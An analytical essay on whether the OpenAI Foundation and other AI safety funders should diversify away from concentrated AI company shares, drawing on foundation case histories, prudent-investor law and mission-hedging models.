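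How quickly the Foundation sells its shares matters more than it first appears. The table shows how much the Foundation, starting with $140.2 billion of stock, would lose from a 10 percent fall in OpenAI's share price after five years of sales. In the last column, the share price grows by 16.6 percent a year.

| Shares sold each year | Cost of a 10% fall, if the price has stayed flat | Cost of a 10% fall, if the price has grown |
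|---|---|---|
| None | $14.0 billion | $30.2 billion |
| A tenth of what is left | $8.3 billion | $17.8 billion |
| A fifth of what is left | $4.6 billion | $9.9 billion |

If OpenAI grows quickly, the Foundation could sell a tenth of its remaining shares each year and still have more to lose from using its veto than it did at the start. If it invested the proceeds elsewhere, it would still depend less on OpenAI, because the loss would be a smaller part of its wealth. But if it spent the proceeds as they came in, almost everything it still owned would be in OpenAI.

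Selling its shares faster would weaken the Foundation in one respect, because its ordinary votes help protect the directors it appoints from dismissal. OpenAI could fix this by amending its charter so that only the Foundation could remove those directors.

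## The risk of an endowment in one company

A steward that sells its shares slowly keeps most of its wealth in a single company. This creates what investors call concentration risk, even if the steward has no veto. A company can fail because of a bad acquisition, a lawsuit or a better rival while the rest of its industry does well. A diversified endowment would lose little from such a failure.

Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, illustrate the benefit of diversification with ten companies that have the same average return and the same risk, and whose returns are independent of one another. An investor who splits money equally among all ten gets the same average return as one who picks a single company, but with a tenth of the variance, the standard measure of how widely results scatter. The investor who picks one company earns nothing extra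 for the additional risk, because anyone can avoid it without giving up average return.

### Average and typical results

Large swings in price also slow the growth of a holding over time. If a share rises 60 percent one year and falls 60 percent the next, its average return is zero, but a holding worth 100 grows to 160 and then falls to 64. With a rise and fall of 16 percent, it would end at about 97.

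Over many years, the usual approximation is:

typical growth rate = average return − ½ × volatility².

Volatility is the standard deviation of the yearly return, and variance is its square. A broad stock fund might have a volatility of about 16 percent, and a young technology company could easily have 60 percent. The typical growth rate is the median, which half of all outcomes beat, and it roughly equals the average return minus half the variance. If both investments return 8 percent a year on average, the fund's typical growth rate is 8 − 1.3 = 6.7 percent. The company's is 8 − 18 = −10 percent, so the typical holding in it shrinks.

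The table shows what a holding worth 1 becomes after ten years, if returns compound continuously and follow the usual bell curve.

| | Broad fund (16% volatility) | One company (60% volatility) |
|---|---|---|
| Average result | 2.23 | 2.23 |
| Typical result | 1.96 | 0.37 |
| Chance of ending with more than at the start | 91% | 30% |
| Chance of losing at least half | Under 1% | 56% |
| Chance of losing at least nine-tenths | Almost none | 25% |

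The averages match because a few enormous successes make up for many losses. For the single company, the best 3 percent of outcomes account for half of the average.

To match the fund's typical result, the single share would need an average return of about 25 percent a year. Suppose the average outcome for OpenAI's shares were the tenfold rise in 15 years that its warrant requires. With volatility of 60 percent, the typical holding would lose a third of its value over that time. Nobody knows OpenAI's true volatility, because its shares don't trade every day. If it were 40 percent, the typical holding would triple.

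### How single companies have done

*Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?* (Bessembinder, 2018) compared every common stock in the main research database since 1926 with one-month Treasury bills, among the safest investments available. Only 42.6 percent of the stocks beat the bills over their lifetimes. The best 4 percent of companies account for the market's entire net gain, and the most common result was a total loss.

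Morningstar's *Do stocks really outperform debt?* reports that the finding surprised even people who study stock returns for a living, although its direction was already familiar. A share can't lose more than 100 percent but can gain any amount, so the average return is well above the median.

These figures probably overstate the danger for a company like OpenAI, because they give a tiny firm that failed soon after listing the same weight as a giant. But shareholders in large, long-established companies can also lose heavily, as the foundation of one of Hewlett-Packard's founders did.

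### Foundations that kept the founder's shares

Before he died in 1996, David Packard wrote to encourage his foundation to keep its Hewlett-Packard stock. The trustees followed his wishes, and at first they did very well. In 1998 his estate gave it another $6.2 billion of the stock, making the foundation the largest in the country.

The foundation's assets fell 63 percent, from $13.1 billion in 1999 to $4.8 billion at the end of 2002, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cutting Its Losses* (2003). Grants account for some of the decline, and American stocks as a whole roughly halved between 2000 and late 2002. But Hewlett-Packard's shares dropped 74 percent, The Daily Record (2003) reported. The newspaper estimated that the average American foundation or endowment held about 70 percent of its assets in stocks, so one with that share in a broad mix of stocks would have lost roughly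 a third of its value.

The Packard foundation cut its grants budget by two-thirds, or $416 million, and laid off 60 of its 160 staff. It ended a program that had paid for science teaching at 30 Native American colleges, which had few other interested donors. It honored the grants it had already promised, and it expected payments on old and new grants to total 8.6 percent of its assets in 2003. Payments like these force a foundation to sell shares while the price is low.

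In the summer of 2002 the board decided to halve its holdings in Hewlett-Packard and Agilent, an HP spin-off, by the end of 2007. The foundation began to diversify only after most of the loss had occurred. Its finance chief, George Vera, told The Chronicle, "We had a great run." The shares had indeed created the foundation's wealth, but they did so before the peak, and the trustees could have kept most of it by selling some of the stock each year.

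The family behind the drug maker Eli Lilly set up the Lilly Endowment, an Indiana charity that had as much as 95 percent of its money in the company. Education Week (2002) reported that the charity's assets fell from $15.6 billion to $12.8 billion during 2001. The endowment kept its shares, and Lilly's drugs for diabetes and weight loss later made it one of the richest foundations in the world, with about $60 billion at the end of 2023. In November 2025 Eli Lilly became the first drug company worth $1 trillion.

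The Danish company Novo Nordisk sells the main competing drugs, Ozempic and Wegovy. A foundation holds about 28 percent of its shares and about three-quarters of the votes. Novo's share price peaked in mid-2024 and had fallen by about two-thirds by the end of 2025, largely because Lilly was winning customers. Investors who predicted the boom in weight-loss drugs could still have lost most of their money by choosing Novo at the wrong time. Someone who believes in AI but holds shares only in OpenAI or only in Anthropic takes the same risk.

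The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that some observers see Novo's foundation as a precedent for OpenAI's, while critics of the comparison point out that Novo's foundation has an independent board and makes large, predictable grants. Novo's foundation also had control of the company when the shares fell. In late 2025 it pushed out most of Novo's directors and installed its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, as the company's chair. Control lets a concentrated owner respond to bad management, but the owner still can't make customers return.

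Britain's Wellcome Trust diversified instead. It owned all of its drug company until 1986, when it sold about a quarter on the stock market. In 1992 it cut its stake to about 40 percent, and in 1995 it accepted Glaxo's takeover offer, which valued the company at about £9 billion. The trust invested the proceeds broadly, and in recent years its endowment has exceeded £30 billion. It might have done better with the right single company, but it has had no loss like Packard's in 2002.

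### Hershey tries to sell

The trustees of the Hershey trust tried to diversify before anything went wrong, and the state stopped them. Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, had no children, and in 1918 he gave his shares in the company to a trust for a boarding school for orphan boys. The school now takes poor children of both sexes. By 2002 the trust held 32 percent of the company's shares and 77 percent of the votes. Those shares made up 57 percent of the trust's $5.8 billion in assets, and the school had well under 2,000 pupils.

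Klick and Sitkoff think the arrangement was bad for both the school and the company. The school depended on one company, and the company's managers grew timid because they feared interrupting the school's income. After the Second World War, Hershey's successor rationed chocolate and built silos to store cocoa beans instead of building factories to meet demand.

The failures of Enron and WorldCom made the trustees more nervous. The trust deed did not require them to keep the company, and in December 2001 the staff of Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, had reportedly urged them to diversify. On July 25, 2002, the Wall Street Journal reported that the trust planned to sell control of the company. The company's shares jumped that day from $62.50 to $78.30.

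Hershey residents held rallies and put up yard signs to oppose the sale, and former trustees spoke out against it. Fisher, who was running for governor, asked the local court to stop the trustees. His main witness, a former chief executive of the company, predicted that a buyer would cut jobs and might start with the old factory in Hershey. The trust's investment adviser testified that its portfolio was twice as risky as a typical college's, but admitted that it had always produced enough income for the school.

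Both sides agreed that the trust should diversify. Fisher's lawyers conceded that its holdings were imprudent but said that it did not need to sell within days or weeks. They argued that the public was the real beneficiary of any charitable trust, so the trustees were not allowed to harm the town. The trustees replied that the public benefits when a charity carries out its purpose, and that this trust existed for the school. On September 4 the judge temporarily blocked the sale.

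The bids came in ten days later. Wrigley, the chewing gum company, offered $12.5 billion in cash and stock, or about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. Nestlé and Cadbury together offered $10.5 billion. On September 17 the trustees argued for ten hours and voted ten to seven to reject every bid. The next day the shares fell from $73.81 to $65. A local opponent of the sale welcomed the decision in the New York Times, calling the company "our cash cow."

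#### What the failed sale cost

Klick and Sitkoff measured the effect with an event study, which estimates how much a share would have moved with the rest of the market on a given day and attributes the rest of its movement to the news. They found that the announcement raised Hershey's value by more than 25 percent and that the cancellation cut it by nearly 12 percent. They estimated that shareholders lost a total of about $2.7 billion. The trust's part was roughly $850 million, or about 15 percent of its assets.

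The estimate of $850 million falls between two rough figures based on share prices. Wrigley's bid implies about 140 million shares. The fall on the last day alone cost shareholders about $1.2 billion, and the trust's 32 percent of that is about $400 million. If the loss is instead measured from Wrigley's $89 bid to the closing price of $65, the trust lost nearly $1.1 billion.

The $2.7 billion is harder to accept as a loss to society, which is how Klick and Sitkoff present it. A buyer may pay extra because it expects to run the company better, but it may also overpay, in which case its shareholders lose what Hershey's gain. The figure also leaves out the cost to workers who would have lost their jobs. Still, $850 million comes to about $62,000 for each of the company's workers, which could have paid for generous severance. Hershey was not sold, but in 2007 it announced layoffs, plant closings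 and a new factory in Mexico anyway.

The trust's Hershey shares were worth $3.3 billion in 2002 and $4.7 billion in 2005. People who opposed the sale can fairly point to this increase, but the trustees could not have foreseen it in 2002, and the school would have borne the loss if the shares had fallen as Hewlett-Packard's did.

All seven trustees who voted to continue the sale later left the board. That November, Pennsylvania passed a law requiring trustees in this position to notify the attorney general and the company's Pennsylvania employees before selling control. If the attorney general objects, the trustees must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the sale is necessary, for example to prevent a significant loss of the trust's assets. *Milton Hershey's Trust*, published by Philanthropy Roundtable, calls the state's handling of the case outrageous but accepts that a trustee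 could reasonably have voted either way.

The Hershey case shows the risk of paying a steward in shares that also carry control. The Hershey trust could not sell most of its stock without giving up control of the company, so the town, the workers and the politicians all had a reason to intervene. The OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint directors comes from its separate Class N shares, so it can sell ordinary shares without provoking the same opposition.

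### The duty to diversify

American law generally expects trustees to diversify, as Hershey's tried to do. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a 1994 model law that most states have adopted, tells trustees to spread their investments unless they reasonably judge that, because of special circumstances, a concentrated holding would serve the trust better. Klick and Sitkoff write that modern law treats a failure to diversify as close to a breach of duty in itself. In 1997 New York's highest court held executors liable for leaving most of an estate in Eastman Kodak shares. Pennsylvania had exempted trusts that existed before 1999 from the explicit rule, which helps explain how the Hershey trust remained so concentrated.

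Most charities are corporations, not trusts. A second model law, from 2006, applies nearly the same duty and the same exception to them, and every state except Pennsylvania has adopted a version. It also requires a charity that receives property to decide within a reasonable time whether to keep it. The law does not cover assets that a charity holds mainly to carry out its mission, such as a museum's paintings.

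A steward could rely on the exception if the shares give it control and control serves its mission. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that publishes summaries of the law, has illustrated the limit of this exception with a case modeled on Hershey. In the example, a school may sell its shares because its charitable purpose does not include keeping the company for the benefit of the town.

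The exception looks weak for most of the OpenAI Foundation's ordinary shares. The shares help protect the directors it appoints from dismissal, but its power to appoint them doesn't depend on the shares. The Foundation could also argue that owning part of OpenAI is a way to share the benefits of AGI with the public. That argument supports keeping some shares, but not keeping nearly all of the charity's wealth in them. A donor's wishes can count as a special circumstance, but the Foundation has no equivalent of David Packard's letter. In practice, only an attorney general is likely to enforce the duty, and Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop a charity from carrying it out.

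### What selling early can cost

The bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX is a recent example of selling too soon. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, put $500 million into Anthropic in late 2021 for 13.5 percent of the company, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*. FTX collapsed a year later, and administrators took over its assets to repay customers. By then new investment had diluted the stake, which the American Bankruptcy Institute put at about 7.8 percent in early 2024.

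The administrators sold it in two parts that year. The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* reports that 24 buyers bought the first 29.5 million shares, with an Abu Dhabi investment company paying $500 million. The remaining 15 million sold for $30 each, according to crypto.news' *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m*. Together the sales raised about $1.34 billion, 2.7 times what FTX had paid.

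Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, November 19, 2026. Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026) calculates that FTX's old stake would have been worth $43.3 billion at that price. This implies that each share sold for $30 in 2024 has since become ten shares. At the November 24 close of $81.91, the stake would have been worth about $36 billion, or 27 times the sale price.

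The administrators had good reason to sell, because they owed customers fixed sums and the price was fair at the time. Dozens of professional investors knew about as much as they did and would pay no more than $30. This case is a poor basis for policy, since newspapers rarely report on stakes sold before a company failed. The table compares this case with Hewlett-Packard, for a holder who starts with 100 in shares and keeps the proceeds of any sale in cash.

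| What the holder did | Anthropic, from 2024 to November 2026 | Hewlett-Packard, during its 74% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Sold everything | 100 | 100 |
| Sold half | 1,415 | 63 |
| Sold nothing | 2,730 | 26 |

Someone who cares only about the average result should keep everything if the chance of the Anthropic outcome is above about 3 percent, assuming Hewlett-Packard's is the only alternative. The gain is large enough to outweigh a 97 percent chance of losing three-quarters of the money.

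A charity shouldn't reason this way, because it funds its best projects first and each further million does less good. Suppose every doubling of its wealth is equally valuable, so that going from $1 billion to $2 billion helps as much as going from $10 billion to $20 billion. The charity should then keep everything rather than sell everything only if the chance of the Anthropic outcome is above 29 percent. It should also judge investments by their typical growth rather than their average.

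How much risk a charity can take also depends on its size. A small safety fund among many others can take more risk, since its losses would barely change the total money available for safety. The OpenAI Foundation is larger than any other American charity, so its losses would hurt the whole field.

### What a diversified fund still holds

A steward that sells its shares in an AI company and buys a broad stock fund will still be heavily invested in AI. Most broad funds weight companies by market value, so companies that have risen most take up more of the fund. At the end of 2025, seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, made up about a third of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies. All seven were spending heavily on AI or selling products for it.

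The fund also indirectly owns stakes in the AI labs. Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI, and both Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic. Anthropic is now a listed company whose shares many funds will have to buy.

If AI companies make up a third of the fund and lose 60 percent of their value while everything else holds steady, the fund loses 20 percent. If one AI company that makes up 2 percent of the fund fails alone, the fund loses 2 percent. Diversifying therefore removes nearly all the risk that OpenAI loses to a rival, but much less of the risk that investors give up on AI. The second risk is real. *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (EconoTimes, 2026) quotes a venture investor who warns that a weak listing by Anthropic could hurt sentiment about AI generally.

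A steward that wants less exposure can buy bonds, or funds that leave out the largest technology companies. The right amount of exposure depends on whether its mission needs more money when AI companies boom or when they crash.

### Selling in stages

An owner of a very large stake can rarely sell it in a day, because a lock-up may forbid it and selling so many shares at once pushes down the price. In Anthropic's listing, for example, the company's filing set out a series of later dates on which existing holders could start to sell. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) warned that billions of locked-up shares could hold down the price over the next year.

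Some holders could sell early. Dina's *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (2026) reports that staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day. The seven co-founders sold even earlier, in the offering itself. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that each sold about 3.4 million shares at the offer price of $83. The first public trade was at $111.50, but five days later the market price was below $83. A charity could ask to sell in the offering on the same terms, and it would have a stronger claim than a founder.

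The market can probably absorb larger stock sales than people fear. Anthropic proposed to sell 825 million shares, worth $68 billion at the final price. According to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, the shares rose on their first day even though American stock indexes were at seven-month lows. A tenth of the OpenAI Foundation's stock was worth $14 billion at the end of 2025, about a fifth of that offering.

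A steward that sells equal amounts throughout a period takes about as much risk as if it had kept everything for a third of that period and then sold it all at once. A three-year sale is therefore about as risky as holding everything for one year, which at 60 percent volatility lowers typical growth by about 18 percent. If the steward expects similar average returns elsewhere, it should accept a 10 percent discount to sell everything immediately, but probably not a 25 percent discount.

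The steward should also sell fastest at the beginning, because the first sales remove most of the risk. The next table shows the typical result after ten years for different mixes of one company and a broad fund, with the same 8 percent average return as before. The calculation is based on the assumptions that the company's shares move partly with the market (a correlation of 0.4) and that the steward trades regularly to keep the mix constant.

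| Part of the endowment in one company | Typical value of 1 after ten years |
|---|---|
| All of it | 0.37 |
| Half | 1.25 |
| A quarter | 1.72 |
| A tenth | 1.90 |
| None | 1.96 |

Cutting the holding from all of the endowment to half adds 0.88 to the typical result, while cutting it from a tenth to nothing adds only 0.06. A steward that hopes for a success like Anthropic's can therefore keep a tenth of its money in the company and give up only that 0.06. If the company then grew 27-fold while the rest kept its value, the endowment would nearly quadruple.

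A charity has less reason than a founder to delay selling its shares, because a founder usually owes tax on the gains and a public charity usually doesn't. It also doesn't have to wait for the company to go public, since FTX's administrators found dozens of buyers for a private company's stock. The California HealthCare Foundation sold its WellPoint shares in blocks over about five years, so its proceeds didn't depend on a single price.

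A schedule for selling the shares works best if the steward agrees on it before receiving them. The Packard trustees saw no reason to sell before the crash, and decided to sell in the middle of it, when selling felt like giving up on a recovery. A steward can write early sales into the deal, along with the right to join any offering and a limit on the length of any lock-up.

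## Whether shares hold their value when the money is most needed

A safety steward needs money more if AI advances faster than governments and researchers can handle than if AI disappoints. In the first case there is more danger to reduce, and another million dollars of safety work could do far more good. So two holdings with the same average value can be worth very different amounts to a steward, depending on how much each would pay out in that case.

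Some people favor keeping shares in the company the steward worries about, because those shares should rise sharply if AI advances quickly. This strategy, called mission hedging, means holding assets that gain value when the problem gets worse. Others expect correlated failure, in which an AI disaster destroys the steward's wealth just when the steward needs the money most.

### Roth Tran's condition

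Roth Tran's *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017) named mission hedging and gave the first mathematical model of it. In one of her examples, a foundation that fights lung cancer could benefit from owning more tobacco shares than an ordinary investor would. If people smoke more, tobacco companies earn more, so the foundation has more money to spend on a bigger problem, and if people smoke less, it loses money but also needs less.

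In the model, a foundation starts with a sum a0 and divides it among assets. An event then changes both the returns on the assets and the amount of harm in the world, and the foundation spends everything it has left on reducing the harm. Roth Tran writes U_A for the usefulness of one more dollar at that point, which differs from one outcome to another. Her condition for moving money from asset k to asset j follows in four steps:

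1. The foundation moves a small fraction d of its money from k to j. In each outcome, its wealth changes by d × a0 × (r_j − r_k), where r_j and r_k are the two returns.
2. Multiplying that change by U_A gives the extra good the foundation does in that outcome.
3. Averaging over all the outcomes and dividing by d gives a0 × E[U_A × (r_j − r_k)], where E means the average.
4. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high at the same time.

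So the move helps if

a0·Cov(U_A, r_j − r_k) + a0·E[U_A]·E[r_j − r_k] > 0.

The first half of the formula favors assets that pay out when money is useful. The second half compares average returns, as an ordinary investor would. An asset with a lower average return can still be the better choice if its timing is good enough.

Roth Tran gives two reasons why a dollar might do more good when a problem gets worse. The damage may accelerate, as when a species loses its last patch of habitat. The remedy may also work in proportion to the problem, as when an advertising campaign that persuades a fixed share of smokers to quit helps more people because more people smoke. Some AI safety work is probably like this, since a method that makes a model safer protects more people when more people use the model.

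She also separates the part of a share's return that follows the whole market from the part that reflects news about one company. Ordinary investors diversify to remove the company-specific part, but a mission hedger wants to keep it if the events that raise the share price also make the problem worse.

A technical breakthrough at an AI lab raises both its share price and the need for safety work, but if a rival takes the lab's customers, its shares fall and the need stays the same. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that on November 23 Anthropic's shares fell 1.4 percent while the Nasdaq, a stock index full of technology companies, rose roughly 6 percent. The need for safety work presumably didn't fall that day.

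Foundations rarely hedge this way. Roth Tran thinks some managers dislike owning companies they oppose, while others worry about losing donors or financing the harm. She found that 64 percent of American private foundations received no donations in 2011, so most had no donors to lose. On financing, she cites a model in which a polluting firm cleaned up only when green investors accounted for at least a fifth of the investment in it. Most foundations own far too little of any company to affect what it does.

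That reassurance doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI and can halt its releases. Roth Tran's basic model assumes that an investment doesn't change the amount of harm. If owning the shares makes the Foundation slower to use its veto, the shares increase the danger they are supposed to hedge against.

### A worked example

Suppose a steward can take 100 in cash, or shares that are worth 100 on average. There are four possible futures.

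| What happens | Chance | Usefulness of a dollar | Cash | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI disappoints | 0.3 | 0.5 | 100 | 20 |
| AI goes well | 0.4 | 1 | 100 | 110 |
| AI advances fast and dangerously | 0.2 | m | 100 | 240 |
| A disaster sinks the company | 0.1 | 8 | 100 | 20 |

The good each payment does is the sum, over all the rows, of the chance times the usefulness times the amount. If m is 5, the shares do 303 units of good (3 + 44 + 240 + 16) and the cash does 235 (15 + 40 + 100 + 80). If m is 1, so that a dollar is no more useful in a dangerous race than in a good future, the cash does more good, 155 units to 111. The two do equal good when m is about 2.6.

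Roth Tran's formula gives the same answer. The average returns are equal, so only the covariance matters, and it is 0.68 when m is 5. Multiplying it by 100 gives 68, the difference between 303 and 235.

In the example, when m is 5, the steward would need 129 in cash to do as much good as it could with the shares, compared with 72 when m is 1. An appraiser would value the shares at 100 in both cases, because m depends on the steward's mission and no market measures it.

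There are good arguments for a high m and for a low one. In a dangerous race the stakes are higher, and governments are more likely to listen to people with worked-out proposals. But there would be little time to spend the money, and AI researchers would cost more to hire.

#### How much to hold

The calculations above assume that the steward's last dollar does as much good as its first, which is roughly true for a small charity. For a large one, we can instead assume that each doubling of its money is equally valuable within each future, and that the table gives the usefulness of a dollar to a steward that has 100. The best choice is then usually a mixture.

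| m | Better choice if every dollar counts the same | Best fraction in shares if every doubling counts the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cash | None |
| 3 | Shares, narrowly | 7% |
| 5 | Shares | 31% |
| 8 | Shares | 53% |

Even if a dollar is as useful in a dangerous race as after a disaster, the large steward should keep only about half its money in shares. The numbers are invented, so they can't establish the right fraction for the OpenAI Foundation, but it is hard to find plausible numbers that would justify keeping nearly all its money in OpenAI, as it does.

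### When nobody can spend the money

Some people worry most about a catastrophe that kills everyone. Neither cash nor shares would be of any use after that, so the steward can ignore what its assets would be worth then when comparing the two.

But any probability given to extinction has to be taken from the other rows. If the disaster in the last row of the table kills everyone, the shares beat the cash by 95 to 75 even when m is 1, because their worst losses come in a future where losses no longer matter.

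Suppose the last row stays as it was, except that half of the fast and dangerous futures end in extinction before the steward can spend anything. With m at 5, the shares fall from 303 to 183 and the cash from 235 to 185. The shares lose their large advantage because a rise in their price is worth nothing to the steward in futures where it can't spend the money.

Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) reaches a similar result for ordinary investors. In his model, people buy AI shares as partial insurance against losing their income to AI, which pushes up the price. A higher chance of extinction makes this insurance less valuable, because AI is most likely to kill everyone in the same futures in which it is powerful enough to produce enormous growth. AI agents wrote most of the paper under Chen's direction, and he warns that its third proposition is wrong as written, but the extinction result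 comes from a separate, simpler calculation that holds.

Chen's model also suggests that mission hedging is expensive. If there is a 1 percent chance each year of a sudden leap in AI that displaces workers, AI shares cost roughly twice as much as other shares per dollar of dividends. A steward that holds them is paying for unemployment insurance it doesn't need. If he is right, a steward with a low m should sell its shares to people who want that insurance.

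### Dickens's case against hedging AI progress

Dickens (2022), in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, tries to put numbers into this kind of calculation. He imagines a donor who sells a little of an old investment and can put the money into either the portfolio with the best return for its risk or a hedge, such as a basket of AI companies. His main model assumes that the usefulness of a dollar rises in step with AI progress.

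Whether shares hold their value when the money is most needed depends mostly on two numbers. The first is how unpredictable AI progress is, since there is little to hedge if everyone knows what is coming. Dickens estimated its volatility at between 4 and 20 percent a year, using three rough measures: the revenue of whole industries, AI systems' scores on standard tests, and forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive.

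The other number is the correlation between the hedge and AI progress, where 1 means they move in perfect step and 0 means they are unrelated. Dickens looked at 66 industries from 1973 to 2013 and found a correlation of only 0.21 between an industry's revenue growth and its share returns. After he removed overall market movements, it was 0.04. One likely reason is that a share price already includes the growth investors expect, so it jumps only when growth surprises them. He guessed that a simple AI hedge would reach 0.2 or 0.3 and that even a clever one would probably not exceed 0.5.

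The next table shows how strong the correlation must be for the hedge to beat a portfolio of the world's stocks and bonds.

| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation the hedge needs |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| Below 10% | No plausible correlation is enough |

Hedging lost to a more sophisticated portfolio that Dickens expected to earn 9 percent a year, even on optimistic assumptions. It also lost in a second model, in which money grows until transformative AI arrives. Dickens thought there was a 70 percent chance that AI safety donors should not hedge at the margin, and a 20 percent chance that he had missed something critical.

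Much of this result comes from borrowing. Dickens's donor can borrow to buy more of the diversified portfolio until it is as risky as the hedge, and it then earns a good deal more than the hedge. Few charities would do this, because a foundation's board would find it hard to defend and American charities can owe tax on investment income earned with borrowed money. Dickens says that investors who can't borrow should probably hedge at the margin.

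#### What has changed since 2022

He had little data on AI companies because almost none were publicly traded. Google did leading research, but its share price depended mainly on advertising. The chip-maker index he tried followed AI test scores about as well as the American stock market did. Investors can now buy shares in Anthropic, whose whole business is AI, so a better hedge probably exists today than any he could test.

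Events since then also support hedging. AI advanced faster than most people expected, and FTX's old Anthropic stake has risen sharply in value since its sale. But this is only one of many possible outcomes. Nvidia, the leading AI chip maker, lost about half its market value in 2022, and ChatGPT was released near the end of that year. A steward that needed money that winter would have found its hedge's value low, even though AI had just become a far more urgent subject.

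Dickens considers whether a donor who owns no AI shares should buy a few, whereas a steward that has just sold control of a lab for shares owns almost nothing else and must decide how many to sell. The first few shares are the most valuable as a hedge, because without them the steward would have little money in a dangerous race. So someone who rejects Dickens's conclusion could still think the steward should sell most of its stake.

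There are two other arguments for AI shares. Some investors think the market underestimates AI, so the shares will earn more than other investments. That is a reason to buy them for profit, whatever the mission. This argument could be strong, since Dickens calculates that, on fairly unfavorable assumptions, the hedge would look better than the world portfolio if it beat the stock market by only one percentage point a year. Others expect AI companies to end up owning much of the economy and fear that a charity without AI shares would become too poor to matter.

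### What a crash would mean

The worked example assumes that a dollar is worth only half as much as usual when AI disappoints, because if the shares collapse, the danger has probably receded too. This is the most comforting part of mission hedging, but it is also the assumption people dispute most.

In *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, a writer on a forum for effective altruists, who try to find the most useful ways to give, worries that donors increasingly hold AI shares, which do well if advanced AI arrives smoothly and would probably collapse if it went badly. A possible answer is that a fall in AI shares most likely means AI has turned out less powerful than investors expected. The writer thinks the technical evidence of rapid progress makes this unlikely.

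Both sides can be right about different crashes, because AI shares can fall for at least three reasons:

- AI stops improving, or customers find it less useful than they hoped. The danger falls with the shares.
- AI keeps improving but the companies can't earn back what they have spent, or interest rates rise, or a recession begins. The danger may recede a little, because labs have less money for training, but most of it remains.
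- An accident or an attack turns customers and governments against the companies. The danger is obvious to everyone and the shares are worth little.

Shares can crash even when the technology succeeds, so a steward's shares may lose their value while the money is still needed. Such crashes are common in the history of new technologies. Railway and internet companies went through them while their inventions went on to change the world. Large falls need not be rare for a single company either. A share with 60 percent annual volatility and an average annual return of 8 percent has about a one in six chance of losing at least half its value over a year.

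People also disagree about what money could achieve during a crash. Some think safety campaigners would look like alarmists who had believed the hype, and legislators would stop listening to them for years. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* instead describes a crash as the best opportunity to restrain the labs, because executives would be short of money and distracted, journalists would turn on them, and the public would be angry about the waste. If that is right, a campaign with cash would be unusually powerful just after AI shares collapsed.

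In the worked example, raising a dollar's usefulness when AI disappoints from 0.5 to 2 moderately increases the m that the shares need to match the cash, from 2.6 to about 3.9. A steward that funds technical research has less reason to raise this value than one that funds political campaigns, because laboratories and researchers don't become more receptive when share prices fall.

### Other donors own the same shares

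Roth Tran's model includes only one foundation, but the usefulness of a steward's dollar depends on how much money other donors have. In AI safety, much of that money depends on the value of AI shares.

The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI. The next largest source is Anthropic. An estimate that Canelakes quotes put the company's Public Benefit Fund, the staff's pledged shares and the company's matching gifts at about $156 billion in total on the first day of trading. All of it is in Anthropic stock. It was worth about $144 billion by the following Monday and about $135 billion at the next day's closing price. The seven co-founders' pledges, worth $112 billion at the offer price, would add to this, but the company's filing describes them as voluntary and revocable.

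Only some of this money will go to AI safety. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) mentions other causes, from global health to animal welfare. It also reports that Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved his Anthropic stake to a nonprofit. Their grant maker, Coefficient Giving, has been the largest funder of AI safety, so both the field's established donors and its new ones hold Anthropic shares.

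Some of the plans tie the steward's money even more closely to the company's value. Anthropic's board may add another 2 percent of the company to the Public Benefit Fund each time the value rises by 50 percent. The OpenAI Foundation's warrant pays only after a very large rise in the share price. Both would add money in a boom but not in a crash.

In *most donors get risk wrong*, Lewars (2026), who advises wealthy donors, writes that he thinks there is a serious danger of shares losing their value when the money is most needed. He writes that if AI valuations crash, most of the effective altruism movement's funding will crash at the same time, and that a dollar "will be worth the most at exactly that moment". He notes that semiconductor and AI hardware shares lost more than $1 trillion in July 2026. When Anthropic's staff could sell some of their shares in April 2026, so many held on that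 buyers couldn't get the amounts they wanted. The staff who kept their shares did well, but many of them now hold most of their wealth in one company.

AI safety has been through something similar. FTX's founder paid for a large charitable fund that supported the field, and people left their jobs to start organizations with its money. FTX collapsed because of fraud in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the money disappeared just as the need for it was growing.

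The worked example can include other donors. Suppose the steward is small compared with the rest of the field, m is 5, and a dollar becomes half as useful when the other donors have twice as much to spend. The table shows how much good the steward's payment does.

| How other donors hold their money | Steward takes cash | Steward takes shares |
|---|---|---|
| All in cash | 235 | 303 |
| Half in cash, half in AI shares | 255 | 215 |
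| All in AI shares | 553 | 235 |

The steward should take the shares when other donors hold cash. When half of the donors' money is in AI shares, the steward does more good with cash, even though m is high enough to favor shares in the original example. Those donors are rich during a dangerous race and can pay for most of the urgent work, but they are poor after a disaster, when a steward with cash may be the only one able to help.

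This is probably the best argument against mission hedging for a safety steward in 2026, and it doesn't depend on predictions about AI. It would be weaker if Anthropic's new donors sold their shares quickly or gave little to safety. Many of them can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

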